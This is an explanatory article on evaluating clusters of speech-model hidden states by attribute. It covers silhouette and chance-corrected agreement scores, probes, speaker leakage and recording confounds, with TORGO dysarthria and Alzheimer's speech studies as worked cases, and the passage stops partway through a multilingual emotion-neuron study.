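# Clustering hidden states by input attribute: recording confounds, unequal class sizes and silhouette scores

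## What it means to cluster a model's hidden states

Clustering hidden states by input attribute is a method for studying how neural networks process their inputs. A researcher runs many inputs through a trained model, saves the hidden states (the numbers the model computes on the way to its output), and checks whether inputs that share an attribute, such as speaker, accent, emotion or medical diagnosis, have hidden states that lie close together. When the inputs fall into clear groups, researchers often take the groups as a sign of how the model organises its inputs. Speech researchers use the method often, and researchers who work on pathology slides, brain scans and single cells use closely related methods.

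Hidden states can also form groups for reasons other than the attribute. Suppose that the patients in a dataset spoke into a hospital's microphone and the healthy volunteers into a laptop. The recordings would differ even if the speech did not, and a model that picks up the difference will put the two groups' hidden states in different places. A difference in device, room, noise, site or corpus is a recording confound when it varies with the attribute. The scores that summarise the groups also depend on the number of examples in each class and the distance measure.

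### From one audio clip to one point

Stuhlmann and Saxer (2025) followed most of the usual steps in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Transformer Layers in Wav2Vec 2.0, XLS-R, and Whisper*, so their set-up is a convenient example. They used 50 clips, averaging 4.9 seconds, from each of 50 speakers in Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recorded speech. One of their models was Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech model from Facebook AI.

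Wav2Vec 2.0 cuts audio into short overlapping windows, one starting every 20 milliseconds, so a 4.9-second clip yields about 245 of them. A first network turns each window into a vector, and 24 further layers then update the vectors in turn, using information from the rest of the clip. A hidden state is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one window, and in this model it has 1,024 numbers. In total, this clip's hidden states contain roughly six million numbers, counting the input to the first of the 24 layers, which Stuhlmann and Saxer call layer 0.

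The label belongs to the whole clip, so researchers combine the 245 hidden states at a layer into one vector, a step called pooling. Mean pooling, the usual choice, averages them coordinate by coordinate. The result is an embedding, a vector of 1,024 numbers that represents the clip at that layer. Averaging blurs brief events and keeps whatever stays constant throughout the clip, including both the speaker's voice and the hum of the room.

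Another way to pool is to take only the last hidden state. *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (2026), a study of language models that accept audio, compared this with mean pooling and found similar trends. With either method, in the models before fine-tuning, the emotion in the voice became harder to read in deeper layers and the sentiment of the words became easier to read. When the attribute belongs to a unit shorter than a clip, researchers can average over just that unit. *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?* (de Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) averaged within each speech sound or each word.

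The researcher also chooses which layer to take the hidden states from. *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?* (2026) summarizes earlier work showing that the lower layers of speech models mainly carry acoustic detail such as pitch and energy, while speaker identity is most prominent in the middle layers. The same clips can therefore look well grouped in one layer and mixed together in another.

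After all this, Stuhlmann and Saxer have 2,500 points at each layer, one per clip, each with a speaker's name attached.

### Scoring given labels, or finding clusters first

Researchers do two different things with such points, and both go by the name of clustering.

Researchers may group hidden states by labels they already have and compute how compact and well separated the groups are, without running a clustering algorithm. *Probing Whisper for Dysarthric Speech in Detection and Assessment* (2025) groups embeddings from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, by whether the speaker has dysarthria, a motor disorder of speech, and computes a silhouette score for each layer.

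Researchers can also hide the labels, let an algorithm find groups, and then compare those groups with the labels. The usual algorithm, k-means, places k centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the mean of its points. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Stuhlmann and Saxer ran k-means at every layer and compared the resulting groups with the speakers' names.

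Scoring given labels tests whether the classes are separate. Finding clusters first is a much stricter test, because the attribute must also be the main way in which the points fall into groups. A model's embeddings might separate two accents clearly and still form their largest groups by the speaker's sex, in which case k-means with two centres will split the points by sex instead of accent.

### The silhouette score

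The most common score for given groups comes from the statistician Peter Rousseeuw. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, wanted a way to check the output of clustering algorithms, because an algorithm told to find k groups will return k groups from any data at all. For each point i he defined two quantities:

- a(i) is the mean distance from i to the other points in its own group.
- b(i) is the mean distance from i to the points of another group, taking whichever other group makes this mean smallest.

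The silhouette of the point is then

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)).

A point's silhouette value runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means the point is much closer to its own group than to any other, a value near 0 means it lies between two groups, and a negative value means some other group is closer on average. A point alone in its group gets 0 by convention. The silhouette score of a dataset is usually the mean over all points (the micro-average), though one can also average within each class first and then over classes (the macro-average).

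For example, four clips might lie on a line, with two of class A at positions 0 and 2 and two of class B at 5 and 7.

| Position | Class | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 2 | (5 + 7) / 2 = 6 | 4/6 = 0.667 |
| 2 | A | 2 | (3 + 5) / 2 = 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| 5 | B | 2 | (5 + 3) / 2 = 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| 7 | B | 2 | (7 + 5) / 2 = 6 | 4/6 = 0.667 |

The mean is 0.583. Doubling every distance doubles both a and b, so the score stays the same. But the score falls if every distance grows by a fixed amount. Adding 10, for example, gives the point at 0 a = 12 and b = 16, which lowers its silhouette from 0.667 to 0.25. The score therefore also depends on the kind of distance used, such as Euclidean or cosine.

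Rousseeuw illustrated silhouette scores with twelve countries, whose pairwise dissimilarity a class of political science students had rated from 1 to 9. An algorithm's best split into two groups had an average score of 0.28, which he read as a fairly weak structure, and a split into three scored 0.33. He also warned against trusting a high average on its own. Seven identical points and one distant outlier, split into a group of seven and a group of one, score 0.88, although the only structure in the data is the outlier.

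Rousseeuw's "groups" were the output of an algorithm. In *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation*, Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas (2024) class the silhouette as an internal measure, one that uses only the data and the grouping and needs no true labels. The formula also works with groups defined by labels such as accent or diagnosis, and speech researchers routinely use it this way. But the score favors compact, roughly round groups, and labels from outside the data may not form such groups.

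### Shuffled labels

A score is hard to interpret without its chance baseline, the value it takes when the labels carry no information. The simplest way to estimate this baseline is to shuffle the labels over the same points many times and recompute the score each time.

The four clips above have only three possible splits into two pairs. The true labels give a silhouette score of 0.583, pairing 0 with 5 and 2 with 7 gives −0.3, and pairing 0 with 7 and 2 with 5 gives about −0.18. Randomly shuffling the labels therefore reproduces the true labels' score one time in three, so a score of 0.583 on four clips is not meaningful evidence that the hidden states cluster by label.

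Real datasets have far more points, but this helps less than one might expect. Suppose three speakers of one accent and three of another each supply 50 clips. Accent belongs to the speaker, and clips from the same speaker resemble each other, so a valid shuffle of the accent labels has to keep each speaker's clips together. Six speakers can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, including the true one. Shuffling the 300 clips individually would produce a far lower baseline and make almost any result look impressive.

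### Agreement scores: ARI, NMI and AMI

When an algorithm finds its own clusters, the researcher needs to measure how well they match the labels. Cluster numbers are arbitrary (cluster 3 may be speaker 17), so the usual measures are based on either how the clusters and labels group pairs of points or how much information the two groupings share.

The Rand index is the share of all pairs of points that are either together in both groupings or apart in both. Two random groupings also agree on many pairs, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales the result: (index − expected index) / (maximum index − expected index). An ARI of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

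Mutual information measures how much knowing a point's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its label. Normalised mutual information (NMI) divides this by an average of the uncertainty in the clusters and the labels, so the result lies between 0 and 1. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) also subtracts the value expected by chance.

scikit-learn's *Clustering*, the user guide of a widely used Python library, includes an example with six points. Their true labels are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and an algorithm has grouped them as 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2. The four measures come out very differently:

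| Measure | Compares | Chance correction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand index | pairs of points | no | 0.67 |
| ARI | pairs of points | yes | 0.24 |
| NMI | shared information | no | 0.52 |
| AMI | shared information | yes | 0.23 |

The correction removes more than half of the apparent agreement. In *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009) compared a fixed "true" grouping with 10,000 random groupings for each number of clusters and averaged the scores. The Rand index and NMI rose steadily as clusters were added, so a random solution with seven clusters tended to score higher than a random solution with three. ARI stayed near zero, as did AMI, which they proposed in the same paper. The effect on NMI is strongest when each cluster holds few points.

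Their formula also gives a baseline for a case like Stuhlmann and Saxer's. With 2,500 clips, 50 speakers and 50 random clusters of equal size, the expected NMI is about 0.14, while the expected ARI and AMI are zero. The formula defines chance as all groupings with the same number of clusters and the same cluster sizes being equally likely, which is exactly what shuffling individual labels produces. ARI and AMI therefore have the weakness described above when many clips come from one speaker.

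Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2016), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, recommend the adjusted Rand index (ARI) when the true classes are large and equal in size, and adjusted mutual information (AMI) when they are unbalanced and some are small.

Agreement scores such as ARI and NMI do not always rise and fall with the silhouette. For the original Whisper model, Stuhlmann and Saxer report that ARI and NMI rose up to layer 7 and then levelled off, while the silhouette stayed flat across all layers. In the later layers of Wav2Vec 2.0, they report that fine-tuning on speaker identification raised the silhouette but lowered ARI and NMI. This can happen because their silhouette appears to describe the groups that k-means found, which can be tight even when they mix speakers.

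### Probes

A third way to look for an attribute is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states while the model stays frozen. If the probe predicts the attribute for new inputs better than chance, the hidden states contain information about it. De Heer Kloots and colleagues trained linear probes to tell 37 Dutch speech sounds apart and tested them only on speakers who were not in the training data. Guessing would be right one time in 37.

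A probe can detect an attribute even when cluster scores for it are low. Suppose four clips cover every combination of two sexes and two accents, and their embeddings have two coordinates. The first coordinate is 0 for women and 10 for men, and the second is 0 for one accent and 4 for the other. A threshold between 0 and 4 on the second coordinate separates the accents perfectly. But the silhouette for accent is −0.26, because each clip is farther from the other clip with its accent than it is, on average, from the two clips with the other accent. The best two-cluster k-means solution splits the clips by sex, and its ARI with accent is −0.5.

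De Heer Kloots and colleagues found something similar in real models. Before computing silhouettes, they reduced the embeddings to 36 dimensions, once with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest overall variation and ignores the labels, and once with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to pick the directions that best separate the classes. Speech sounds scored significantly higher with linear discriminant analysis, while words scored about the same with both methods. They suggest that language-specific information about speech sounds may occupy a small part of the space, where it is easy to extract but has little effect on plain distances. Using the labels to pick directions could also produce separation by chance, so they fitted the linear discriminant analysis on one set of speakers and computed the silhouettes on another.

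### When class and microphone coincide

Rousseeuw stated that computing a silhouette requires only the distances between the points and their division into groups. The calculation does not depend on what the groups represent.

If the two class A clips at 0 and 2 have one accent and were recorded on a headset, and the two class B clips at 5 and 7 have another accent and were recorded on a phone, then dividing the clips by accent or by microphone gives the same two groups. Both attributes therefore score 0.583, and their scores would be equal for any layer, distance measure or number of clips, as long as each accent is always recorded on its own microphone. ARI, NMI and AMI would also be the same for both attributes. Testing a probe on new speakers doesn't show which attribute it uses if the new speakers of each accent were recorded on the same microphone as before. Shuffling the labels doesn't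 help either, because it only rules out chance, and the microphone has a real effect on the recordings.

Recording both accents on both devices does help. Suppose the four positions stay the same, with the headset clips at 0 and 2 and the phone clips at 5 and 7, but accent A is now at 0 and 5 and accent B at 2 and 7. Grouping the clips by microphone still gives a silhouette score of 0.583, while grouping them by accent gives −0.3. If the model had placed the clips by accent, the two scores would be swapped. In most real datasets, the attribute and the recording conditions overlap only partially, and the question becomes how much of the score each can account for.

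The speaker study has a version of this problem. Volunteers record for Common Voice on their own devices, usually at home, so one speaker's recordings often share a microphone and a room as well as a voice. Stuhlmann and Saxer also drew their speakers from five languages. Their clusters may well reflect voices, but the design doesn't rule out microphone, room or language.

### Three claims and the evidence each needs

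A paper that reports well-separated groups may be claiming that the labels are separated in this dataset, that the attribute causes the separation, or that the model uses the separation to produce its output. Authors easily shift between these claims. In *Probing Whisper for Dysarthric Speech in Detection and Assessment*, the silhouette score peaks around layer 13, close to where mutual information and classification accuracy peak, and declines little in higher layers. The paper presents this as support for the hypothesis that Whisper's encoder maps different types of speech to distinct subspaces. The agreement between the measures is evidence that they were calculated correctly, but it is weaker evidence about what causes the separation, since all of them use the same embeddings and labels.

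The easiest claim to support is that the hidden states in a dataset are separated by label. This requires a separation score reported with its layer, pooling method and distance measure, and a baseline from shuffled labels that accounts for repeated speakers. If a probe or projection was fitted, it also requires testing on held-out speakers. The claim is still true if a recording confound caused the separation.

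To show that the attribute causes the separation, a researcher has to vary the attribute while keeping the recording conditions fixed, or at least use data in which the two do not coincide. Comparison models can also help. De Heer Kloots and colleagues ran their Dutch tests on four models of the same design, one each trained on Dutch, English, 23 European languages and non-speech sounds. The English model scored significantly higher on Dutch words than the non-speech model. Had they tested the English model alone, its grouping of Dutch words might have looked like knowledge of Dutch. They think it more likely that the model is simply better at encoding acoustic differences between words. The Dutch and multilingual models scored higher still, which points to an effect of the language itself.

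Scores computed on the hidden states alone can't show whether a model uses the separation to produce its output. De Heer Kloots and colleagues gathered some evidence on this by fine-tuning each model to transcribe Dutch. On their main test set, the Dutch model got 10.4% of words wrong, the multilingual model 12.7%, the English model 21.5% and the non-speech model 43.5%, an order that matches the earlier analyses. But this is a correlation across four models, and fine-tuning changes the hidden states that the earlier analyses measured. The researchers caution that probe results and task performance need not go together. As a next step, they propose feature removal, which means deleting the information about an attribute from the hidden states, running the rest of the model, and checking whether the transcription changes. Other researchers have already manipulated information about speaker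 gender in speech recognisers this way. The test needs a control because deleting any part of a hidden state may harm the output. If removing the attribute does no more harm than removing a random part of the same size, the model probably wasn't relying on that attribute for the task, even if the clusters were clearly separated.

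## Whisper and impaired speech: when patients and controls were recorded differently

TORGO, a corpus of recordings from people with and without dysarthria, is useful for testing whether clusters come from the attribute or the recording, because several research groups have studied the same speakers. *Probing Whisper for Dysarthric Speech in Detection and Assessment* (Yue, Kayande and colleagues, 2025) used it to study Whisper's layers. *On Using the UA-Speech and TORGO Databases to Validate Automatic Dysarthric Speech Classification Approaches* (Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi, 2022) had already found that several classifiers could tell TORGO's patients from its controls using only the parts of the recordings where nobody was speaking.

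### What the Whisper study found

TORGO contains 21 hours of English words and sentences from 15 speakers, eight with dysarthria and seven without. Yue and colleagues ran every clip through Whisper-medium, whose 24-layer encoder turns audio into hidden states that a decoder then turns into text. At each layer, they averaged each clip's hidden states into one embedding of 1,024 numbers and trained a linear probe on the embeddings to tell dysarthric from typical speech.

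The probe was right 94.4% of the time at the best layer. The same probe scored between 75.2% and 82.8% on filterbank features, which record the sound's energy in each of 80 or 128 frequency bands (Whisper-medium receives audio as 80 such bands). The lowest score is only about 10 points above the 65.1% that a probe would get by always answering "typical", since typical speakers supplied about two thirds of the clips. The probe was most accurate at layers 13 to 15, which is consistent with the silhouette peak near layer 13.

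Yue and colleagues based their claim about "distinct subspaces" largely on the accuracy, which was still high at the last encoder layer. A speech recogniser has to output the same word whoever says it, so its later layers might well have discarded the differences between impaired and typical speech. Fine-tuning Whisper to transcribe TORGO barely changed the results, and the best accuracy was 93.4%.

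The measurements do not establish that the two groups occupy distinct subspaces. In linear algebra, a subspace is the set of points reachable by combining certain directions, so groups in distinct subspaces would vary along different directions. A two-class linear probe compares two weighted sums of the same 1,024 numbers, so its prediction depends only on position along one direction. A silhouette score depends only on distances. Probe accuracy and the silhouette score could both be high even if the two groups varied along the same directions and one group was shifted relative to the other. Testing for distinct subspaces would require finding the main directions of variation within each group and measuring the angles between them. The distinction matters here because steady background noise in one group's recordings could also shift that group.

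### Fifteen speakers and 17,586 clips

The study's clip counts add up to 17,586, which sounds like a lot of evidence. But dysarthria, like accent, belongs to the speaker, so a speaker's thousandth clip adds little. Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this. If N clips come from speakers with m clips each, and ρ is the share of the variation between clips that comes from differences between speakers, the clips are worth about

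N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent observations. TORGO has about 1,172 clips per speaker. If ρ is 0.1, the corpus is worth about 149 independent clips, and if ρ is 0.5 it is worth about 30. As ρ approaches 1 the number falls to 15, one for each speaker. These values of ρ are only illustrations, and the real value will differ from layer to layer.

The repeated speakers also affect the probe, because it can do well on new clips by recognising familiar voices, a problem called speaker leakage. Suppose the hidden states held no trace of dysarthria but did distinguish each voice. A probe could learn that eight voices have one label and seven the other, and then correctly label any further clip from those 15 people. Millet and Zeghidour (2018), in *Learning to detect dysarthria from raw speech*, warned that a random split of TORGO could reduce the task to speaker identification, and they kept the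 speakers in their training, validation and test sets separate.

Yue and colleagues divided the clips into five folds and trained the probe five times, each time testing it on the fold they had left out. They balanced the folds by class, so each contains about 307 clips of mild dysarthria, 285 of moderate and 636 of severe. They don't mention balancing or separating speakers, and some people's clips must have been in both training and test data. Keeping each speaker in one fold would require at least five speakers at each severity level, or 15 speakers with dysarthria in total, but TORGO has only eight.

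Yue and colleagues take the small error bars across folds as a sign of consistency, but error bars from folds that share speakers don't measure how much the accuracy would vary with new speakers. They also trained a probe to predict severity, and its best accuracy was 94.1%, almost the same as for detecting dysarthria, which ought to be easier. With only eight patients, a probe that can identify the speaker can also predict the severity. Whisper may instead represent severity very clearly, and the published scores fit either explanation.

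The silhouette score involves no training, so this kind of leakage doesn't apply to it, but it does need a chance baseline, which the study doesn't report. One could be computed by shuffling the labels of whole speakers, as the previous section recommended for repeated speakers. There are 6,435 ways to choose eight "patients" out of 15 people, which is enough for a useful baseline. This would show whether the peak at layer 13 is higher than expected from an arbitrary division of these 15 voices.

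### Where the noise in TORGO comes from

Even a silhouette score well above that baseline could come from differences in how speakers were recorded. Rudzicz, Namasivayam and Wolff (2011) created the dataset described in *The TORGO database of acoustic and articulatory speech from speakers with dysarthria* to help engineers build speech recognisers for people with speech impairments. For that purpose, some variety in recording conditions does no harm and can even help. They matched their first seven patients with controls of similar age and the same gender, and planned three sessions for every speaker. In two, the speaker sat inside an electromagnetic articulograph, which tracks small sensors on the tongue, lips and jaw. In the third, cameras followed markers on the face.

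A head-mounted microphone and an eight-microphone array 61 centimetres away recorded each TORGO utterance simultaneously. According to the corpus's web page, the University of Toronto's *The TORGO Database*, the articulograph's field sometimes added random noise to the head-mounted microphone's recordings and, to a lesser degree, to the array's. The team left out the worst of these recordings and did not release the cleaned audio it made for its own experiments. The noise in a TORGO clip therefore depends partly on the microphone and the type of session. The recording plan was the same for patients and controls, but the released files may not be equally balanced, because the team dropped some recordings and people who speak slowly get through fewer prompts in an hour.

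Schu and colleagues estimated each utterance's signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of the speech with the power of everything else on a logarithmic scale. The average was 2.1 decibels for controls and −4.0 for patients. Speech is therefore about 1.6 times as powerful as the noise in a typical control clip, while the noise is about 2.5 times as powerful as the speech in a typical patient clip. Utterances varied widely, with standard deviations of 13 to 15 decibels, so the groups overlap a great deal. Other estimators gave different absolute values but also showed a considerable gap between the groups.

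A gap in signal-to-noise ratio does not prove that the recording conditions differed, because a quieter voice also has a lower ratio in the same room, at the same distance from the same microphone. Dysarthria often affects loudness, and TORGO's patients averaged 4.1 out of 8 for control of volume on the clinical assessment that Rudzicz and colleagues used. Telling a weak voice from a noisy room requires examining the background noise in parts of the recording where no one is speaking.

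### Classifying people by their pauses

Schu and colleagues did this with voice activity detection, which marks each moment of a recording as speech or non-speech. They used a speech recogniser to align the known transcript with the audio, which showed where each word started and ended, and treated everything outside the words as non-speech. They chose 62 utterances per speaker with matching content. These totalled 201 seconds per speaker on average, 76 of speech and 125 of non-speech.

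They then trained seven kinds of classifier on the speech alone, on the non-speech alone, and on whole utterances. To prevent leakage, they used a leave-one-speaker-out test. A classifier trains on everyone except one person and labels each of that person's clips, and the person is then classed as a patient or a control by majority vote. This is repeated for every person, and the accuracy is the share of people, rather than clips, with the right label. Schu and colleagues describe 14 speakers, but their percentages fit 15 (a score of exactly 60.0% in all three training runs is nine people out of 15). With 15 speakers, calling everyone a patient would score 53.3%.

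| Features and classifier | Speech | Non-speech | Whole utterance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,373 standard acoustic measures, support vector machine | 60.0% | 82.2% | 71.1% |
| MFCCs, support vector machine | 60.0% | 88.9% | 57.8% |
| Sparsity features, support vector machine | 73.3% | 93.3% | 73.3% |
| Spectrogram, convolutional network | 53.3% | 77.8% | 68.9% |
| Features learned from spectrograms | 71.1% | 100.0% | 91.1% |
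| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 60.0% | 57.8% | 60.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0, frozen | 55.6% | 57.8% | 57.8% |

MFCCs compactly describe the shape of a sound's spectrum, and the sparsity features describe how the energy in each frequency band is distributed over time. In the first five rows, the classifiers scored 20 to 29 points higher on the pauses than on the speech. The person being tested was never in the training data, so the classifiers can't have succeeded by memorizing individuals. They must have used a consistent difference between the patients' pauses and the controls'.

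Background noise is the obvious explanation, but pauses can also carry traces of the disorder. TORGO's patients had some trouble controlling their breathing while speaking, averaging 5.3 out of 8 on the clinical scale, so their pauses may contain more audible breaths. Speech recognisers also make more mistakes on impaired speech, and a badly placed word boundary leaves some speech in the "non-speech" segments. The classifiers also had about 60% more non-speech than speech to work with (125 seconds against 76). Even so, the pauses are unlikely to reveal more about a speech disorder than the speech does. But because of these factors, the non-speech accuracy is only an upper limit on how much the recording conditions explain in this test.

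Speech also seems to make the cue harder for some methods to detect. Classifiers using MFCCs identified 88.9% of people from the pauses but only 57.8% from whole utterances, which contain the same pauses. So a cue in the pauses does not necessarily determine how a classifier labels the full recording.

### What wav2vec 2.0 does with silence

The last two rows are the most relevant to Whisper, since wav2vec 2.0 is also a large speech model. The frozen version, which is closest to what Yue and colleagues did, got only 57.8% on non-speech. Schu and colleagues suggest that its training on noisy speech makes its embeddings less sensitive to recording conditions. OpenAI also trained Whisper on large amounts of varied audio, so it may be similarly insensitive.

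However, the frozen model also reached only 55.6% on speech, about one person in 15 better than chance in some runs and no better in others. Since it couldn't detect dysarthria from speech, we can learn little from its failure on silence. The cause may be the small network on top, which Schu and colleagues trained with the low learning rate they used for fine-tuning. On UA-Speech, a larger corpus of dysarthric speech that also has a noise difference between patients and controls, the frozen model was again near chance on both kinds of segment, while the fine-tuned one reached 95.2% on speech and 97.6% on non-speech. wav2vec 2.0 can therefore pick up whatever distinguishes the groups in those pauses, at least when it is fine-tuned to tell them apart.

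A later test on TORGO suggests the opposite of the 57.8% result. In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) fed wav2vec 2.0 embeddings to a different classifier, which combines many small decision trees. It scored 0.90 on silence alone and 0.87 on full recordings, using a weighted F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms and equals 1 when every answer is right. Jouaiti and Ma tested on about a fifth of the speakers, which in TORGO means roughly three people, so one atypical person could move the score by about a third.

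They also removed background noise with software and repeated the test. The score on silence fell to 0.71, while the score on full recordings rose slightly to 0.91. This partly supports the view that wav2vec 2.0 detects the impairment itself when speech is available. It may also mean that the software removed steady noise but left other recording differences, such as how each microphone alters the sound. Loudness alone doesn't seem to explain the result on silence. Using 88 hand-designed acoustic measures, Jouaiti and Ma found that loudness mattered most to the classifier, but silence still gave 0.92 after they equalised the recordings' volume.

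The clearest evidence that this kind of embedding encodes the recording site comes from UCLASS, another corpus Jouaiti and Ma used. Everyone in it stutters, so there was no diagnosis to predict, and they predicted the recording site instead. wav2vec 2.0 embeddings scored 0.85 on full recordings and 0.89 on silence.

Recording differences can have a large effect, as research on Alzheimer's disease shows. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on the Pitt corpus, in which people with and without the disease describe a picture. The model identified the disease with 98.9% accuracy from the silences alone. On a Mandarin corpus with the same task, accuracy from the silences was 57.3%, close to guessing. Reducing the noise and evening out the volume lowered accuracy on the Pitt silences to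 63.1%, and on the full Pitt recordings from 97.2% to 82%. The same treatment barely changed accuracy on the full Mandarin recordings, from 81% to 80.7%, so it probably didn't destroy much information about the disease.

Liu and colleagues ran another check that avoids the problem of breaths in the pauses. They trained the model on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech from the same corpus, labelling each interviewer with the diagnosis of the person they were talking to. The model predicted these labels correctly 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% on the Mandarin corpus. Interviewers may speak a little differently to someone with dementia, but a shared room and microphone are the simpler explanation for most of the gap.

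They also took the last-layer features of the model they had fine-tuned on Pitt silences and reduced them from 1,024 numbers to five with principal component analysis. Classifiers using those five numbers were still at least 98.1% accurate, so a recording difference had become one of the main ways in which the hidden states varied. This matters for clustering because k-means and silhouette scores respond mostly to such variation. Fine-tuning had pushed the model towards separating the two groups, so a frozen model may show the separation less strongly.

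Neither Schu and colleagues nor Jouaiti and Ma tested Whisper. The recordings that Yue and colleagues used contain a non-speech cue that separates patients from controls, and a related model can detect cues of this kind. It is not yet known whether Whisper's embeddings also carry this cue, or how much of the 94.4% or of the silhouette peak it explains. Running the same probe on Whisper's embeddings of the pauses, leaving out one speaker at a time, would largely answer these questions.

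### How a device difference becomes a class difference

Even a partial recording confound can matter. Suppose three things determine a clip's position along some direction in the hidden states. Being a patient adds A, the attribute effect. Being recorded on a headset instead of a table microphone adds D, the device effect. All other variation averages to the same constant c in both groups.

If a share p1 of the patients' clips came from the headset, the patients' mean position is c + A + D × p1. If a share p0 of the controls' clips did, their mean is c + D × p0. Subtracting one from the other gives

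gap between the class means = A + D × (p1 − p0).

The device matters only as far as the two groups used it unequally. A few cases show what this can do:

| Attribute effect | Device effect | Patients' share on headset | Controls' share on headset | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 1.6 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| −1.6 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

In the top row, dysarthria has no effect on the hidden states, yet the class means are 1.6 apart. If the two devices are easy to tell apart, a probe that labels a clip "patient" whenever it detects the headset will be right for 90% of clips. The middle row has the same gap, but there it comes from dysarthria instead of the device, and the class means alone can't show which of the two caused it. In the bottom row, the device completely hides a real effect of dysarthria, so a recording confound can also make clusters disappear.

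Comparing patients and controls within one device removes the device's effect, because D appears in both means and cancels. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, however, only a tenth of the controls' clips come from the headset, perhaps all from the same person. With shares of 1 and 0, the two groups share no device, so this comparison is impossible. The formula also assumes that the device shifts both groups by the same amount, which may not hold if, for instance, a microphone distorts loud voices more than quiet ones.

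TORGO is well suited to this calculation because its two microphones recorded the same utterances simultaneously. The average difference between the two embeddings of an utterance therefore directly estimates D, with the speaker, words and room held fixed. The released files are in separate folders for each microphone, so anyone can count p1 and p0. The University of Toronto also marks each session as articulograph or video, so one could similarly estimate the effect of session type by comparing clips of the same words from the same speaker. If D × (p1 − p0) were small compared with the observed gap at layer 13, this would rule out the microphones and the articulograph as the main cause, although other differences in noise between the groups could remain.

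The paired files carry a risk too. Yue and colleagues don't specify whether they used recordings from one microphone or both. If they used both, a random split could put one recording of an utterance in the training data and the other in the test data. Those two recordings would match even more closely than two clips from the same speaker.

Another way to shrink the device term is to change the audio so that both groups' recordings contain the same noise. *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection* (2024) describes a method that adds to every utterance some noise from a randomly chosen utterance of the other group, which makes the noise a less useful guide to the diagnosis. The researchers tried this with a frozen wav2vec 2.0 among other models and kept speakers separate between training and test. Added noise can't undo everything a microphone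 does to a voice, and it also covers up some of the speech.

### Comparing the hidden states with the raw input

Any claim about how a model organises its inputs also needs a comparison with those inputs. If patients and controls already form two groups in the raw audio features, finding the same groups at layer 13 shows that Whisper preserved them but not that it created them.

For example, in *Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)*, Heigold, Variani and colleagues (2026) collected short spoken questions from 700 people in 26 locales (a language as spoken in one region) and used k-means, given the number of speakers, to group the clips by speaker. They compared embeddings from wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, another speech model trained without transcripts, with plain spectrograms, which only show how much energy each frequency has at each moment. They scored the clusters with the V-measure,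 which is high when each cluster contains one speaker and each speaker falls into one cluster. In many locales the spectrograms matched or beat the large models. For Telugu speakers in India, the spectrograms scored 0.97 out of 1.

If Heigold and colleagues had tested only the two models, the tight clusters could have been mistaken for evidence of what the models had learned about voices. They conclude that basic acoustic properties are often enough to tell speakers apart in clean recordings. Those properties may reflect the speaker's device and room as well as the voice, since all three affect the spectrogram.

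The filterbank scores of 75.2% to 82.8% in the Whisper study are a useful comparison of this kind. They show that much of the difference between the groups is already present in the input, and that Whisper makes the labels easier to decode with a linear probe. Because the folds share speakers, Whisper's gain of 12 points or more could reflect clearer encoding of dysarthria, of the 15 individual voices, or of the recording conditions. Yue and colleagues give no silhouette score for the filterbank features, so there is no input baseline for the peak at layer 13. Computing silhouettes for the filterbanks and for every layer, once on the speech and once on the pauses, would show where the separation first appears and whether it depends on speech.

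## Emotion and accent: when each language comes from its own corpus

In TORGO, patients and controls followed the same recording plan, so their recording conditions differed only in part. Multilingual studies often lack even this overlap, because researchers take each language from a different corpus. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) used separate corpora in *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, where they investigated whether models that accept speech represent emotions the same way across languages. They studied individual neurons rather than clusters, but recording confounds are just as much of a problem.

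### How the study chose emotion neurons

The study used four open models: Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Each model received a clip and classified its emotion as anger, fear, happiness, sadness or neutral. Each layer of the part that generates the answer has thousands of units, which the paper calls neurons. Each neuron has a "gate" value that controls how much it contributes to the layer's output.

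Zhao and colleagues kept only clips that the model had labelled correctly, up to 50 per emotion in each language, and counted how often each neuron's gate was positive for each emotion. A neuron's score for its most frequent emotion is that emotion's rate minus the next highest rate, and its score for every other emotion is 0. If its gate is positive 60% of the time for anger, 45% for sadness and less often for the rest, it scores 0.15 for anger. They took the top 0.5% of neurons for each emotion as that language's emotion neurons. They chose neurons in eight languages and kept four more (French, German, Persian and Russian) for testing.

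Different languages gave mostly different neurons. The Jaccard similarity of two sets (the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either) was usually below 0.10. Two sets of 1,000 neurons with a similarity of 0.10 share about 180, whereas two random sets of that size, each 0.5% of all neurons, would share only about five. The paper nevertheless calls the overlap minimal. It doesn't report the overlap between two samples of 50 clips per emotion from the same corpus, which would be a more useful comparison because those sets wouldn't be identical either.

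### Splitting activation into shared and specific parts

To measure how much of a neuron's response to emotion is the same across languages, Zhao and colleagues split its activation frequency in language ℓ for emotion e into a sum:

P(ℓ, e) = m + u(ℓ) + b(e) + γ(ℓ, e) + noise.

- m is the neuron's average activity.
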